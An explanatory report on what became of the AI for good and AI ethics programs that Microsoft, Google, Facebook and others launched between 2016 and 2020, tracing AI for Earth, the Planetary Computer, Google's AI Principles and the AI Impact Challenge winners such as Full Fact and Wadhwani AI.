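# What happened to the AI for good and AI ethics programs that technology companies launched in the late 2010s

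## What the companies launched and how to judge what became of it

Between 2016 and 2020, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and other technology companies launched programs meant to make artificial intelligence serve the public. Some gave money or computing power to charities and universities. Others created teams, boards or written rules to govern the companies' own products. Most were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required the company to make or keep. One program closed in little more than a week, and several are still running in late 2026.

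### Two kinds of program

An AI for good program gives money, computing or staff time to apply AI to social, health or environmental problems. Microsoft's AI for Earth, for instance, gave environmental researchers free use of the company's cloud computers. An ethics program is a team, board or set of principles meant to govern how a company builds and sells its own AI. One example is Google's AI Principles, which included a promise not to build AI weapons. Another is a responsible AI team, whose employees look for harms in the company's AI products and try to reduce them.

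Academics also separated AI for good from AI ethics. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, surveyed 1,176 conference papers on applying AI to social problems and excluded "second-order problems", meaning questions about the fairness and accountability of the AI itself. They counted 18 papers for 2008 and 246 for 2019, so the companies were joining a movement that university researchers had already begun. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good*, described ethics codes and AI for good as two linked reactions to public worry about AI.

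The two kinds of program share an origin, but success means something different for each. Berendt pointed out that the people AI for good is supposed to help usually don't pay for it, so no market price shows what a project is worth. A company can keep funding a tool that nobody uses, or drop one that works, without losing customers. An AI for good project therefore has to be judged by what happened outside the company, such as whether a flood warning reached a village in time. Its cost is known from the start because the company decides how much to spend.

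An ethics program works by stopping or delaying products and sales, so its main cost is lost revenue, with salaries a small part. Outsiders rarely hear about these lost sales. A company may therefore have good reasons to keep its grants and shrink its ethics team. Anyone who judges the two together will take the grants as evidence that the company restrains its own business, or take the closure of an ethics team as proof that the grants were worthless.

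### The launches, 2016 to 2020

These were the main launches, with the size where the company announced one:

- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for joint work on responsible AI.
- July 2017: AI for Earth began with $2 million for one fiscal year, according to Microsoft's *Announcing AI for Earth*.
- October 2017: DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, opened a research unit on ethics and society.
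- December 2017: Microsoft raised its commitment to $50 million over five years, in a post titled *AI for Earth can be a game-changer for our planet* (2017).
- April 2018: OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its Charter.
- 2018: Facebook started the Society and AI Lab to study the social effects of its algorithms.
- June 2018: Google published seven AI principles and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue. It announced no budget or headcount for applying them.
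- October 2018: Google opened the AI Impact Challenge, a $25 million grant competition. The following May Google named twenty winners out of 2,602 applicants.
- March 2019: Google appointed an advisory council of eight outsiders.
- April 2019: Microsoft (2019) put AI for Earth and two sister programs, for accessibility and humanitarian work, at $115 million over five years.
- By 2020: Amazon and the US National Science Foundation were co-sponsoring a $20 million research program on fairness in AI, which *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) lists among the industry's ethics spending.

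Microsoft's $115 million includes the $50 million for AI for Earth, so adding the two inflates the total by almost half.

### What prompted them

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract with the US Defense Department to supply AI tools for analyzing drone footage as part of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative. The news site Gizmodo disclosed the contract in March 2018. By April more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against it, as Fortune (2018) recounted, and the count later passed 4,000. They asked Google to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy never to build "warfare technology". They also argued in their letter, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, that the contract would damage the brand and Google's "ability to compete for talent". At least a dozen people resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud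 business, told her staff that the contract would expire in March 2019 with no follow-on contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

Google published its AI Principles the same month. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, but the company said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October it stopped bidding for another Pentagon contract, partly because the work might breach the principles, and at the end of that month it announced the $25 million in grants. Detrick (2018), in *After Its Tough Year in A.I., Google Is Giving $25 Million*, described the grants as the latest in a series of efforts to repair Google's reputation in AI. An Associated Press report, *Google to give away $25 million to fund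 humane AI projects* (2018), likewise described the wider initiative as an attempt to ease fears about lost jobs and about AI that kills. The order of events fits that reading for Google, but the reaction to Maven cannot explain AI for Earth, which Microsoft launched eight months before Google's work on Maven became public.

The employees' leverage did not last. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a protest letter, later rising to about a thousand, but management did not back down. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported several reasons why employees had less influence than before: layoffs had weakened tech workers, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organize, and competitors had already accepted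 similar terms. The pressure behind the 2018 principles depended on a labor market in which Google feared losing its engineers.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal prompted Facebook's program. In March 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy had harvested the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users to influence their votes. Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that the company's chief technology officer then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team on the social impact of its algorithms. Hao concluded that the team ended up concentrating on algorithmic bias because progress there helped Facebook avoid regulation, whereas work on misinformation threatened its growth. Facebook gave a blander account, saying it created the team because AI raised hard questions about privacy and fairness and the standards were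 still emerging. The two accounts are compatible, since a company's reasons for creating a team can differ from its managers' reasons for limiting the team's work.

Studies of face recognition added a more technical kind of pressure. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned faces made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two standard test sets, so a developer who relied on them could easily have missed the problem. The vendors responded, and a follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 found much smaller gaps in the systems that *Gender Shades* had named, as *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts.

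However, the repair was limited to what outsiders had measured. *Saving Face* (2020) compared gender classifiers from Microsoft and Amazon, which outsiders had already audited, with one from Clarifai, which they had not, and found notably larger disparities in Clarifai's. In the same test, Microsoft's gap between lighter and darker faces was 0.13 percentage points on gender classification but more than 18 points on another task. A fall in measured bias is therefore weak evidence that a company's internal ethics team did its job, since a public audit can produce the same fall.

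Commercial rivalry was a factor in all of these programs. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at large technology companies, and nearly all cited outside pressure as a primary reason their jobs existed. One remarked that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. The grants could also bring in cloud customers. Amazon and Microsoft dominated the sale of cloud services to government, and Google was trying to enter that market. A research group that builds its tools on free Microsoft computing has a reason to keep using Microsoft's services when the grant ends, and Microsoft said in 2017 that it would help promising grantees turn their projects into commercial services.

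*The Grey Hoodie Project* goes further and compares the industry's spending on ethics to the tobacco companies' funding of research after the public had turned against them. The comparison has some force as an account of motive, but it can't be used to judge results, because a grant made for the sake of a company's reputation can still pay for a working landslide warning.

### Six ways a program can end up

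"Shut down" and "still going" are too coarse for what followed. Six outcomes cover the cases:

- Continued: the program still runs under its original purpose. Google's flood forecasting, a pilot in 2018, now operates worldwide.
- Lapsed: the program reached the end of its announced term and the company did not renew it. Google's Maven contract, though no charity, ended in this way.
- Converted: the program became part of a commercial product. Microsoft named this in 2017 as a possible future for some of the advances made under AI for Earth.
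- Absorbed: the staff or duties moved into another unit and the original unit ceased to exist. In 2020 Facebook merged its Society and AI Lab with a privacy team to form Responsible AI.
- Dissolved: the company closed the unit and did not visibly reassign its work. Google did this to its outside advisory council in April 2019.
- Rewritten: the written promise stayed in force but its content changed. In February 2025 Google took the pledge on weapons out of its AI Principles.

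The labels describe what happened and do not assign blame. A company breaks no promise when its grant program ends on schedule, while a company can keep a set of principles in force for years after removing the most important clause.

### Three traps in the record

Comparing Microsoft's $50 million with Google's $25 million as if both were cash would be misleading. *Microsoft investing $50 million in AI climate-change program* (2017), a press report, described grants of free access to Microsoft's technology, and Microsoft wrote that its first 35 or so grants were for access to Azure, its cloud service, and to its AI tools. A recipient cannot pay a salary with a cloud credit, and a credit with a list price of $10,000 costs the provider only what it spends on running machines that might otherwise have stood idle. Microsoft did not say in its announcements what price it used to value the computing.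 Some of its grants did include cash, and Microsoft (2018) offered financial support as well as cloud access in a $1 million scheme with National Geographic. Google's competition was closer to ordinary philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Google expected to make grants of $500,000 to $2 million, with cloud services on top.

Name changes also make programs hard to track. Someone who searched for Facebook's Society and AI Lab after 2020 would find nothing and might record a closure, while someone who found Responsible AI might record a launch, even though both names refer to the same people. Google's charitable arm is harder to classify. In November 2024 it announced a $20 million fund for AI in science, which *Google.org's $20 million fund for AI and science* (Johnson, 2024) introduced as new funding. The same donor funded the 2018 competition, but the new fund has a narrower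 purpose and different intended recipients. It makes sense to call a program continued only when both its purpose and its funding have survived, even if its name has changed.

The last difficulty is that news coverage favors conflict. A dozen resignations at Google made international headlines in 2018. By April 2019, AI for Earth had supported 230 projects in more than 60 countries, but Microsoft gave that figure near the end of a regional press release about six Australian grants. A program that runs for eight years without conflict gives journalists little reason to cover it. Lapses may be the least visible outcome, since the company has no reason to announce one and the press has no dispute to report.

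### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Company posts are reliable on dates, promised sums and grant terms, because false statements about these would be easy to expose. They are much less reliable on results and on anything embarrassing. Google told its employees that Maven was worth only $9 million, but SiliconANGLE (2018) reported a figure of $15 million from leaked emails, and The Intercept (2019) wrote that executives saw the potential for a contract of $250 million a year.

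Leaks correct the official account in this way, but they come mostly from people with a grievance and rarely concern programs that are going well. Many of Hao's sources at Facebook spoke anonymously because they had signed nondisclosure agreements or feared retaliation. Those are good reasons for anonymity, but readers can't check what anonymous sources said.

Grantees know best what a program gave them, but their statements are often published by the donor. In the Australian press release, the head of a farming startup estimated that its AI could cut farmers' herbicide costs by 95%. The statement is decent evidence that the project existed but poor evidence of its effect, because it came from a business with something to sell and was published by the company that supported it. Practitioners tend to be franker when writing for other researchers. In *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021), a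 team that builds such projects with outside partners admitted that it had difficulty measuring its own impact.

Independent studies are few and mostly small. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had made ethics their job or their cause, and who were better placed to explain why the jobs existed than what product managers did with the advice. Shi and colleagues counted papers, which may never lead to working tools. Independence is also a matter of degree. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) notes that large technology companies help finance many of the organizations that study them, including the field's main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. This funding is a reason to check who paid for a finding, but not a reason to dismiss it. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, presented *Gender Shades* at the first meeting of that same conference.

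## Microsoft's AI for Earth and its AI for Good Lab

Microsoft's AI for Earth began by offering free computing and grew to include the Planetary Computer, a large catalog of satellite and environmental data. In 2025 Microsoft introduced a paid version of the Planetary Computer for businesses and governments. The AI for Good Lab, a group of Microsoft data scientists founded in 2018, stayed closer to its original purpose. In 2026 it still works with charities, universities and governments and has branches on several continents.

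### How the pledge grew to $165 million

The first year's $2 million was for grants of cloud computing, training in AI tools, and a few "lighthouse" projects meant to show what the technology could do. Thorp-Lancaster's *Microsoft wants to tackle environmental issues with new AI for Earth program* listed three lighthouse projects already under way in July 2017. One produced land cover maps for conservation, another put sensors and drones on farms, and a third tested whether "smart" mosquito traps could monitor the health of wild species.

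By October Microsoft had made its first 20 grants, to researchers in ten countries. The grants provided $235,000 in Azure computing, an average of less than $12,000 each. Smart Cities Dive counted 37 grants by December, when Microsoft raised its commitment to $50 million. Brad Smith, the company's president, justified the increase with results from organizations already using Microsoft's technology. Microsoft credited The Yield, an Australian farm technology company, with cutting rain-related closures of oyster harvests by 30%, which gave growers four more weeks of harvest a year. Smith wanted AI for Earth to spread such successes, so the program had a commercial model from early on.

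Microsoft then added four sister programs, each with its own five-year budget:

| Program | Launched | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Earth | July 2017 | $50 million |
| AI for Accessibility | May 2018 | $25 million |
| AI for Humanitarian Action | September 2018 | $40 million |
| AI for Cultural Heritage | 2019 | $10 million |
| AI for Health | January 2020 | $40 million |

VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches AI for Cultural Heritage program* gives the launch dates of the second and third programs and the $10 million for heritage, and Neowin's *Ai for good* gives the humanitarian budget. The accessibility figure is the April 2019 total of $115 million minus the budgets of the other two programs. The heritage program brought the total to $125 million, and the health program brought it to $165 million, the figure Microsoft (2020) gave for all five.

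The health program's first partners included BRAC, a development organization founded in Bangladesh; the Novartis Foundation, which works on leprosy; and Seattle Children's Research Institute, which studies sudden infant death. Ten weeks after the launch, Microsoft redirected the program to COVID-19 research, as it announced in *Mobilizing AI for Health to fight against COVID-19* (2020). The program could change course that quickly because it had a fixed budget but no fixed list of projects. This also makes it hard to check five years later whether Microsoft kept its promise, which consisted of a sum of money and a list of themes.

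### What the grants contained

By the end of 2021, AI for Earth had made more than 850 grants to organizations working in 110 countries, according to Microsoft's *Environmental Sustainability Report*. Microsoft valued the Azure credits in those grants at more than $20 million, which is the clearest figure for actual spending. The average grant was worth about $23,500 in computing, twice the average of the first 20 grants.

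Those credits amount to two-fifths of the $50 million. Staff, training, cash awards and the Planetary Computer could account for much of the rest, but outsiders can't check the split. The sums were small by Microsoft's standards. In the same report, the company recorded a $100 million donation to Breakthrough Energy's Catalyst, an outside climate initiative. That was about five times the value of all the computing it had given to AI for Earth's grantees in more than four years.

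Early grants usually included some training along with the Azure credits. Partners made larger or more specialized awards possible. Microsoft raised its joint fund with National Geographic to $1.28 million because of the number of good applications. One winning project aimed to improve irrigation in Uganda. In 2020 Microsoft offered $1 million in grants with a network of biodiversity researchers. In 2021 it offered another $1 million with the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental body, for early users of the Planetary Computer. The first eight winners also received access to a separate collection of satellite data on Azure.

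Some grantees did work that would have been impractical by hand. Researchers used Azure and high-resolution satellite images to count 92 billion trees. Scientists at the Alaska fisheries center of NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, worked with Microsoft on AI tools to speed up wildlife surveys. The Egyptian government, one of 116 grantees who worked on water, built a trial system that identifies crops on small farms from satellite images and forecasts how much water the crops will need.

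Microsoft also built tools directly for partners, including PrevisIA, which it developed with the mining company Vale for Imazon, a Brazilian environmental organization. The system uses data on terrain, land cover, towns and roads to estimate which parts of the Amazon are most at risk of deforestation, and anyone can see the results on a public dashboard. The data include unofficial roads, which help with prediction because loggers often build them before they clear the forest. Microsoft's account does not establish whether the forecasts saved any forest. That would take evidence from Brazilian authorities.

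### From free computing to a paid product

Under Smith's December 2017 plan, Microsoft would first make small grants, then invest more in the most promising projects, and finally build the resulting advances into "platform-level services", some of them its own. The Planetary Computer came out of that last step, although its engineers built most of it from scratch.

The Planetary Computer opened to a limited group in April 2021 and soon had more than 500 registered users. Its core was a catalog of more than 30 major environmental datasets, totaling 24 petabytes (24 million gigabytes). Microsoft had converted the files to a consistent format, and an interface let researchers' own software search them by place and date. No university department could download that much data, so researchers also needed computers close to where Microsoft stored it. A free service called the Hub supplied them.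 Wynn and Dockstader's *Looking for an Alternative to the Microsoft Planetary Computer Hub?* lists a programming environment, graphics processors for machine learning, and a free mapping program on a virtual Windows machine among the Hub's features, and credits it with making it much easier for individual researchers to start.

Bruno Sánchez-Andrade Nuño led the project for a little over two years. When he left, he wrote in *Today is my last day leading Microsoft's Planetary Computer* that he had started from zero, with a budget to deliver one of Microsoft's four main environmental commitments. The catalog was receiving millions of requests a month. He called it "a profitable business opportunity" and argued that open data and open software would create "a natural anchor for commercial services." In other words, researchers would come for the free data, and some would later need storage and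 computing that Microsoft could sell. He had reason to praise his own project, but his account of the business case is credible because Microsoft acted on it.

In 2023 Microsoft moved the Planetary Computer into Azure Space, its business selling cloud services to satellite operators and users of their data. *Azure Space innovating into the future* still linked the catalog to Microsoft's environmental goals. In it, Microsoft also announced partnerships with the mapping software company Esri and the image analysis company Synthetaic, and promised "customers" faster insights from space data.

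The free Hub closed in June 2024. The *Big Geodata Newsletter* of ITC, a Dutch university faculty for geographic information, reported that Microsoft said it was tightening security across all its systems. This is plausible, since the Hub let outsiders run their own code on Microsoft's machines. Closing it also removed a cost from what was now a commercial unit. The catalog and its interface stayed open. Wynn and Dockstader, who work for Esri and were promoting its product, suggested that Hub users switch to a version of Esri's software that runs beside the catalog. Researchers need an Esri license and an Azure account to do this, and they have to monitor the cost of analyses that run for hours.

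Two months later Microsoft laid off one of the team's engineers and several of his teammates in a reorganization. He wrote in a farewell post, *What's Next? (2024 edition)*, that the project would continue without them (Augspurger, 2024). His earlier posts show why a free catalog needs engineers. When the team added images from the Sentinel-5P satellite, the software first drew their outlines so badly that a search by location would have been useless. In 2023 he prepared a more convenient copy of some US river forecasts but warned that it would disappear, because the team had no system for keeping it up to date.

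The catalog kept growing after the layoffs. It held more than 120 datasets and 50 petabytes in May 2025, and Microsoft now says it holds more than 140 datasets and 80 petabytes, more than three times its size in 2021. Anyone can still use it, and Briefly's *Visualizing the world with Planetary Computer*, which excerpts a 2026 technology column, describes the data as free.

The paid version, Planetary Computer Pro, opened for public testing in May 2025. It stores a customer's private data in the same format as the public catalog, and the customer pays for storage, processing and transfers. *Introducing Microsoft Planetary Computer Pro* (Zhan, 2025) lists insurance, power grids, threat detection and military surveillance among the product's intended uses, along with deforestation and biodiversity. Some of the early customers Microsoft named do environmental work, including Space Intelligence,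 which measures forest cover and carbon, and Impact Observatory, which produced a global land use map in less than a week by running its model on 1,000 virtual machines.

A feature that Microsoft previewed in November 2026 shows how the free and paid services connect. In the company's example, a bank that lends to farmers copies satellite images from the public catalog into its own paid account. The software then calculates a weekly measure of plant health for each field, and the bank's risk team uses it to decide which farmers to call. An environmental group could use the same calculation to monitor a drought if it could pay for the processing.

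AI for Earth therefore counts as partly converted. The public catalog continues and has improved, and Pro did not put existing public data behind a paywall. However, the program began by giving away computing, which researchers now have to find elsewhere. This will hardly affect a national space agency, but a small charity may be unable to use the free data because it can't afford to analyze it.

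### One grantee, from 2017 to 2024

The Chesapeake Conservancy, a nonprofit in Annapolis, Maryland, was among the first AI for Earth grantees. It wants to protect 30% of the land that drains into the Chesapeake Bay by 2030. Much of that land belongs to private owners, so the Conservancy has to know what is happening on individual parcels before deciding where to spend its money.

Microsoft helped the US Geological Survey and the University of Vermont produce maps of 206 counties at a resolution of one meter. The older national land cover maps have a resolution of 30 meters, so each square covers 900 times as much ground, and a strip of trees along a stream may not show up separately from the surrounding field. The mapmakers classify objects in aerial photographs and add height measurements from lidar, a laser scanner. The photographs may be up to three years old.

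Solar farms spread faster than that, so the Conservancy and Microsoft built an AI system that finds ground-mounted solar panels in recent satellite images. Joel Dunn, the Conservancy's chief executive, said in Microsoft's 2023 announcement that the system allowed his staff to "regularly track" one of the fastest causes of land use change in the region. He added that they still had to fit the solar maps into a complete and current picture of land use. This is better evidence than a count of grants, because the partner identified a task and said that its staff were using the tool to do it. But it is still a customer's statement in a company's marketing, and Dunn did not name a parcel that the Conservancy had protected as a result.

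The project continued after the original grant program stopped emphasizing free computing. Mike Evans, a data scientist at the Conservancy, first used the Planetary Computer with only his own Python code, then added Esri's paid software in 2024. According to Wynn and Dockstader, he did so because colleagues could share one familiar program and future partners would prefer menus to code. They did not attribute the change to the Hub's closure. The Conservancy could make the move because it had a data scientist and established partners, which many recipients of a $23,500 grant would not have had.

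### The AI for Good Lab

AI for Earth mostly gave organizations computing and training, and left them to build their own tools. The AI for Good Lab lends out its own data scientists. Juan Lavista Ferres, the lab's director, said in Microsoft's *FYAI*, an August 2025 interview, that it does this because most AI experts work in technology and finance, and organizations working on social problems often can't hire them. In one of its first projects of this kind, Microsoft looked for causes of sudden infant death.

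The lab has kept growing through several rounds of cuts elsewhere at Microsoft. In the 2023 layoffs, the company closed its ethics and society team, Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. By 2025 the lab had staff in Kenya, South America and the United Arab Emirates. Neowin described its Abu Dhabi office as focused on food security and climate. The lab's website now lists six branches that pair Microsoft's scientists with local researchers.

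The lab's projects overlap with the themes of the older grant programs. Its humanitarian work includes HASTE, a system that assesses damage after a disaster. For health, it has developed algorithms that check smartphone video of premature babies for a blinding eye disease, intended for hospitals without a pediatric eye specialist. In Kenya, it forecasts malnutrition. It also built SPARROW, a solar-powered device that collects images and sounds of wildlife in remote places and processes them on the spot. Lavista Ferres hoped to have SPARROW running on every continent by the end of 2025, and it remained a featured project in 2026.

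The lab also makes grants. It marked Microsoft's 50th anniversary by offering $5 million in cloud credits for AI projects in Washington state, according to the company's *News & features*. A second program, LINGUA, funds open datasets for languages that AI systems handle poorly. Slator's *Microsoft’s AI for Good Lab Announces LINGUA Awardees* reported that the European round opened in September 2025 and that Microsoft named the recipients early in 2026. Open datasets can remain useful after the grant ends, which is harder to achieve with cloud credits.

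The lab's publications include a 2024 book on its work in sustainability, humanitarian action and health. GeekWire's *Can AI save the world?* recounted a story behind the book, in which Microsoft's researchers used machine learning to find patterns in underwater recordings of beluga whales. Another group heard about the work and asked whether the method could detect banned weapons in audio from the Syrian war, and it could. A central team that sees both problems can notice that they are similar, which an organization that receives only computing credits has no easy way to learn.

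Lavista Ferres described the flood mapping project in the most detail. Ordinary satellite cameras can't see through the clouds that usually come with floods, so the lab used radar. A radar satellite sends radio waves to the ground and measures the echo, which works at night and through cloud. Still water usually appears dark because it reflects the waves away from the satellite. The lab built a model using ten years of this data and worked with partners in Kenya, Ethiopia and Spain and at the United Nations.

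In Ethiopia, the model found nearly three times as much flood-prone land as existing datasets. It also found the known flood zones, which is a useful check but can't show how many of the new areas were false alarms. After Kenya's May 2024 floods, the lab estimated that 75,000 hectares, about 2% of the country's cropland, were flooded or at risk. A food agency could use such a figure to estimate the lost harvest. Lavista Ferres did not say which agency used it or what the agency did, so the public evidence of use is weaker than for the Chesapeake solar maps.

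His answer on measuring impact has the same gap. He said the lab defines impact separately for each project and asks whether and how much it has improved people's lives. Outside experts help the lab decide what would count. This is sensible for a group that works on both giraffes and eye disease, but it produces no total that an outsider could follow from year to year. Most of his examples concerned accuracy and speed, such as measuring deforestation in days instead of months. A faster map helps only if a government sends someone to the forest, which the lab can't control.

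Microsoft also uses the term "AI for good" more broadly than it once did. Of the twelve most recent posts in the *AI for Good* category of its policy blog, published between November 2025 and September 2026, six are about how widely people use AI and who is being left behind. One announces a $19 billion investment in Canada. Only one, on the weather model Aurora, presents a tool for an environmental problem. Lavista Ferres wrote or co-wrote several of the twelve, including two reports on the worldwide spread of AI. The figures in those reports can help governments find places without adequate internet access or training, and can also help Microsoft find new customers.

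## The twenty winners of Google's AI Impact Challenge

Google divided $25 million from Google.org, its charitable arm, among twenty winners. The average grant was $1.25 million, more than fifty times the value of the computing in Microsoft's average AI for Earth grant. The winners also received cloud credits, coaching from Google's AI staff, and a six-month training program. The best-documented tools were still in use years after the original grants ended, although Google stopped paying for one of them in 2025.

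### How Google chose them

Applications came from 119 countries, and Google reported that 40% were from organizations with no previous experience of AI. According to its review of the contest, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence* (2019), about 55% of the nonprofits had never worked with AI, while 85% of the academic institutions were already using it. More than half of the applications came from organizations with fewer than 25 employees.

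Over 200 experts from inside and outside Google judged the applications on five criteria. Applicants had to show a clear path to a real-world benefit and a realistic plan, including access to usable data. Their projects had to be able to grow or serve as a model for others, comply with Google's AI Principles, and use AI to do something that would not otherwise be possible.

Some applicants fell short on that last point. Several wanted to use deep learning to match people from underserved groups with suitable legal information, but Google concluded that a program following fixed rules could achieve similar results faster and for less money.

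The twenty winning projects included a landslide warning system at Pennsylvania State University, a tool from Fondation MSF to help medical staff choose antibiotics, and software that translates Portuguese into Brazilian Sign Language. Google asked the winners to publish their work as open source where they could responsibly. Open-source release gave a project a better chance of outlasting its grant, since other people could copy and maintain the code.

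### Five of the winners

The table covers five of the twenty winners. Leaving out the other fifteen doesn't mean their projects ended. Google announced only the total, so the table lists individual grants only where the winner or the press reported them. The usage figures come from Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* and Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management in Cotton*, a report on the 2021 growing season.

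| Winner and project | 2019 grant | Latest known status | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact (UK): finding claims to check | $2 million | Running in 2026 without direct Google funding | 29 organizations in 14 countries in 2025 |
| Wadhwani AI (India): cotton pest warnings | $2 million | Part of a national pest monitoring system in 2025 | 6,284 farmers used the app at least once in 2021 |
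| HURIDOCS (Switzerland): searching human rights documents | Not itemized | Second Google.org grant in 2023 | Free, open-source software; no user count |
| Makerere University (Uganda): air pollution sensors | Not itemized | Sensors deployed; status in 2026 not established | Sensors mounted on motorcycle taxis |
| WattTime (US): power plant emissions | Not itemized | Active in April 2021; status in 2026 not established | Contributed to a global emissions coalition |

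Wadhwani AI, HURIDOCS and Makerere's AI laboratory were among the fifteen winners of Google.org's next large AI contest. Makerere's second grant was for a different project, a phone attachment that helps diagnose disease from microscope images. The repeat grants suggest that Google was satisfied with these organizations, but they provide little evidence of how much the farmers, lawyers or patients benefited.

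### Full Fact

Full Fact is a London charity that checks claims by politicians, journalists and social media users. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) reports that by 2016 the charity's leaders had realized that people could no longer monitor every broadcast and platform.

Full Fact's $2 million grant was worth £1.6 million at the time. *Full Fact secures $2 million Google AI grant to fight misinformation*, a Journalism.co.uk report, described the charity's work with Africa Check and Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checker. The contest payments listed in Full Fact's *Funding* add up to about £627,000, so some of the award may have gone to partners, though the list may be incomplete. Seven Google developers also worked with the charity for six months.

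The software collects text from news sites and social media and transcribes broadcasts. In 2019 Full Fact's engineers adapted BERT, a Google model that analyzes text but does not generate it, to recognize different types of claim. They trained it on tens of thousands of hand-labeled examples. The system now processes more than 300,000 sentences a day, picks out checkable claims, and compares them with earlier fact checks. It can often recognize a debunked claim even when a politician has reworded it.

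Full Fact later added generative models to estimate how much harm a claim might do, based on how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. Fact-checkers see the results on a web dashboard and decide what to investigate.

More than 40 organizations in over 30 countries have used the tools at some point, including fact-checkers covering Nigeria's 2023 presidential election. The table's figure of 29 organizations is for 2025 alone. Some users pay; ARIJ, a network of Arab investigative journalists, spent £93,474 on Full Fact's AI services in 2024. Such payments are better evidence of demand than a download count, but the sales were far too small to replace Google's support.

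The original grant ran for three years, and Google kept funding the tools afterward. In 2024 Full Fact received more than £1 million from Google, directly or through funds the company supported, out of a total income of £2.9 million. *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) itemizes about £849,000 of this. The largest item was £443,482 for the AI software, and smaller grants paid for work on subjects such as election misinformation.

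In October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had either cut or not renewed all of this funding. At the end of the year the charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt that Full Fact had continued its fact-checking, technology and policy work but was probably publishing fewer fact checks than a year earlier.

The loss hardly shows in the charity's 2025 income, which rose to £3.05 million and still included about £360,000 from Google and its charitable fund. Another £259,726 came through a European network of fact-checkers for Prebunking at Scale, a project to warn people about false stories before they spread widely. Faktograf's *Prebunking at scale* names Google.org as the project's funder, so some Google money was also reaching Full Fact indirectly. Most of the lost income should therefore show up in 2026.

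Full Fact blamed politics, saying it believed that the decisions of Google and other large American technology companies "are influenced by the perceived need to please the current US administration". In its Christmas 2026 appeal, Big Give's *Fighting misinformation*, it told donors more definitely that the companies had cut funding "to avoid becoming targets themselves".

Google does not appear to have explained the cut publicly. Its closest comment was about a different decision, in June 2025, to stop showing the conclusions of fact checks as special labels in its search results. A spokesperson told the International Fact-Checking Network that this was a "minor cleanup" that affected very few results. At the time, Full Fact wrote in *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) that it did not know why Google had made the change.

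Some evidence supports Full Fact's explanation. Meta had ended its fact-checking program in the United States in January 2025. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that Google also stopped funding AAP FactCheck in Australia, so dissatisfaction with Full Fact's tools is unlikely to be the whole reason. But Google may have just changed its funding priorities, and Full Fact has published no evidence from inside Google about the company's motives. The charity is also using its explanation to raise money.

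Other fact-checkers need new donors too. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% of organizations reported a fall in revenue. Full Fact has since won £400,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, but the money pays for the first year of a new project to measure how reliable AI chatbots are.

The tools survived because Full Fact owned the rights to them, and the charity's engineers were still developing them in June 2026. "We thankfully own the IP to those tools," Frankel said. If Google had owned the software, Full Fact might have lost it along with the money. But the charity still has to pay staff to maintain the software constantly as platforms and forms of misinformation change.

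### Two projects that grew

Wadhwani AI, a nonprofit institute, used its grant to develop CottonAce, an app that tells Indian farmers when to spray against bollworms. The farmer sets two traps baited with a chemical that attracts male moths, empties them onto a white sheet and photographs the catch. An AI model counts the moths. The app compares the count with the level at which the pest is likely to cause a financial loss, then displays a green, yellow or red alert. Yellow and red alerts come with advice on which pesticide to use and how much. Farmers who have the app pass its advice to neighbors who don't.

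Google.org wrote in its *Impact Report 2025* that CottonAce had increased farmers' profits by 20% and reduced pesticide use by 25%. It cited no study for either figure. In an earlier post, Google wrote more cautiously that farmers "have reported" the gains.

The figures may come from surveys in 2020. According to Wadhwani AI, an agricultural university in Dharwad found a statistically significant rise in income among farmers who followed the app's advice. An outside agency then surveyed users in four districts and found higher net profits. Wadhwani AI gave no percentages, but AgroPages reported that an independent assessment found that profit margins rose by "up to 26.5%" and pesticide costs fell by up to 38%, which are the best results rather than averages.

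In 2021 Wadhwani AI ran a more demanding test. It compared 577 app users with 479 farmers from the same villages who did not have the app. The combined results for five states were:

| Measure | App users | Comparison farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pesticide sprays | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Cotton bolls damaged | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Yield (quintals per acre) | 5.06 | 4.78 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and damage was slightly higher among the app users. Some results within individual states were significant. App users in Telangana had less damage and higher yields, and those in Gujarat sprayed less. Wadhwani AI stressed these favorable results, but it had made 14 comparisons within states, and making more comparisons raises the odds that some will look significant by chance.

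The study did not report profit. A 20% gain is still possible, because a small change in the harvest can cause a much larger change in profit. Suppose a farmer sells cotton for 100 rupees and spends 70 growing it. If the harvest is 6% larger, roughly the difference in the trial, and costs stay the same, profit rises from 30 rupees to 36, or by 20%. But the larger harvest in the trial could have been due to chance.

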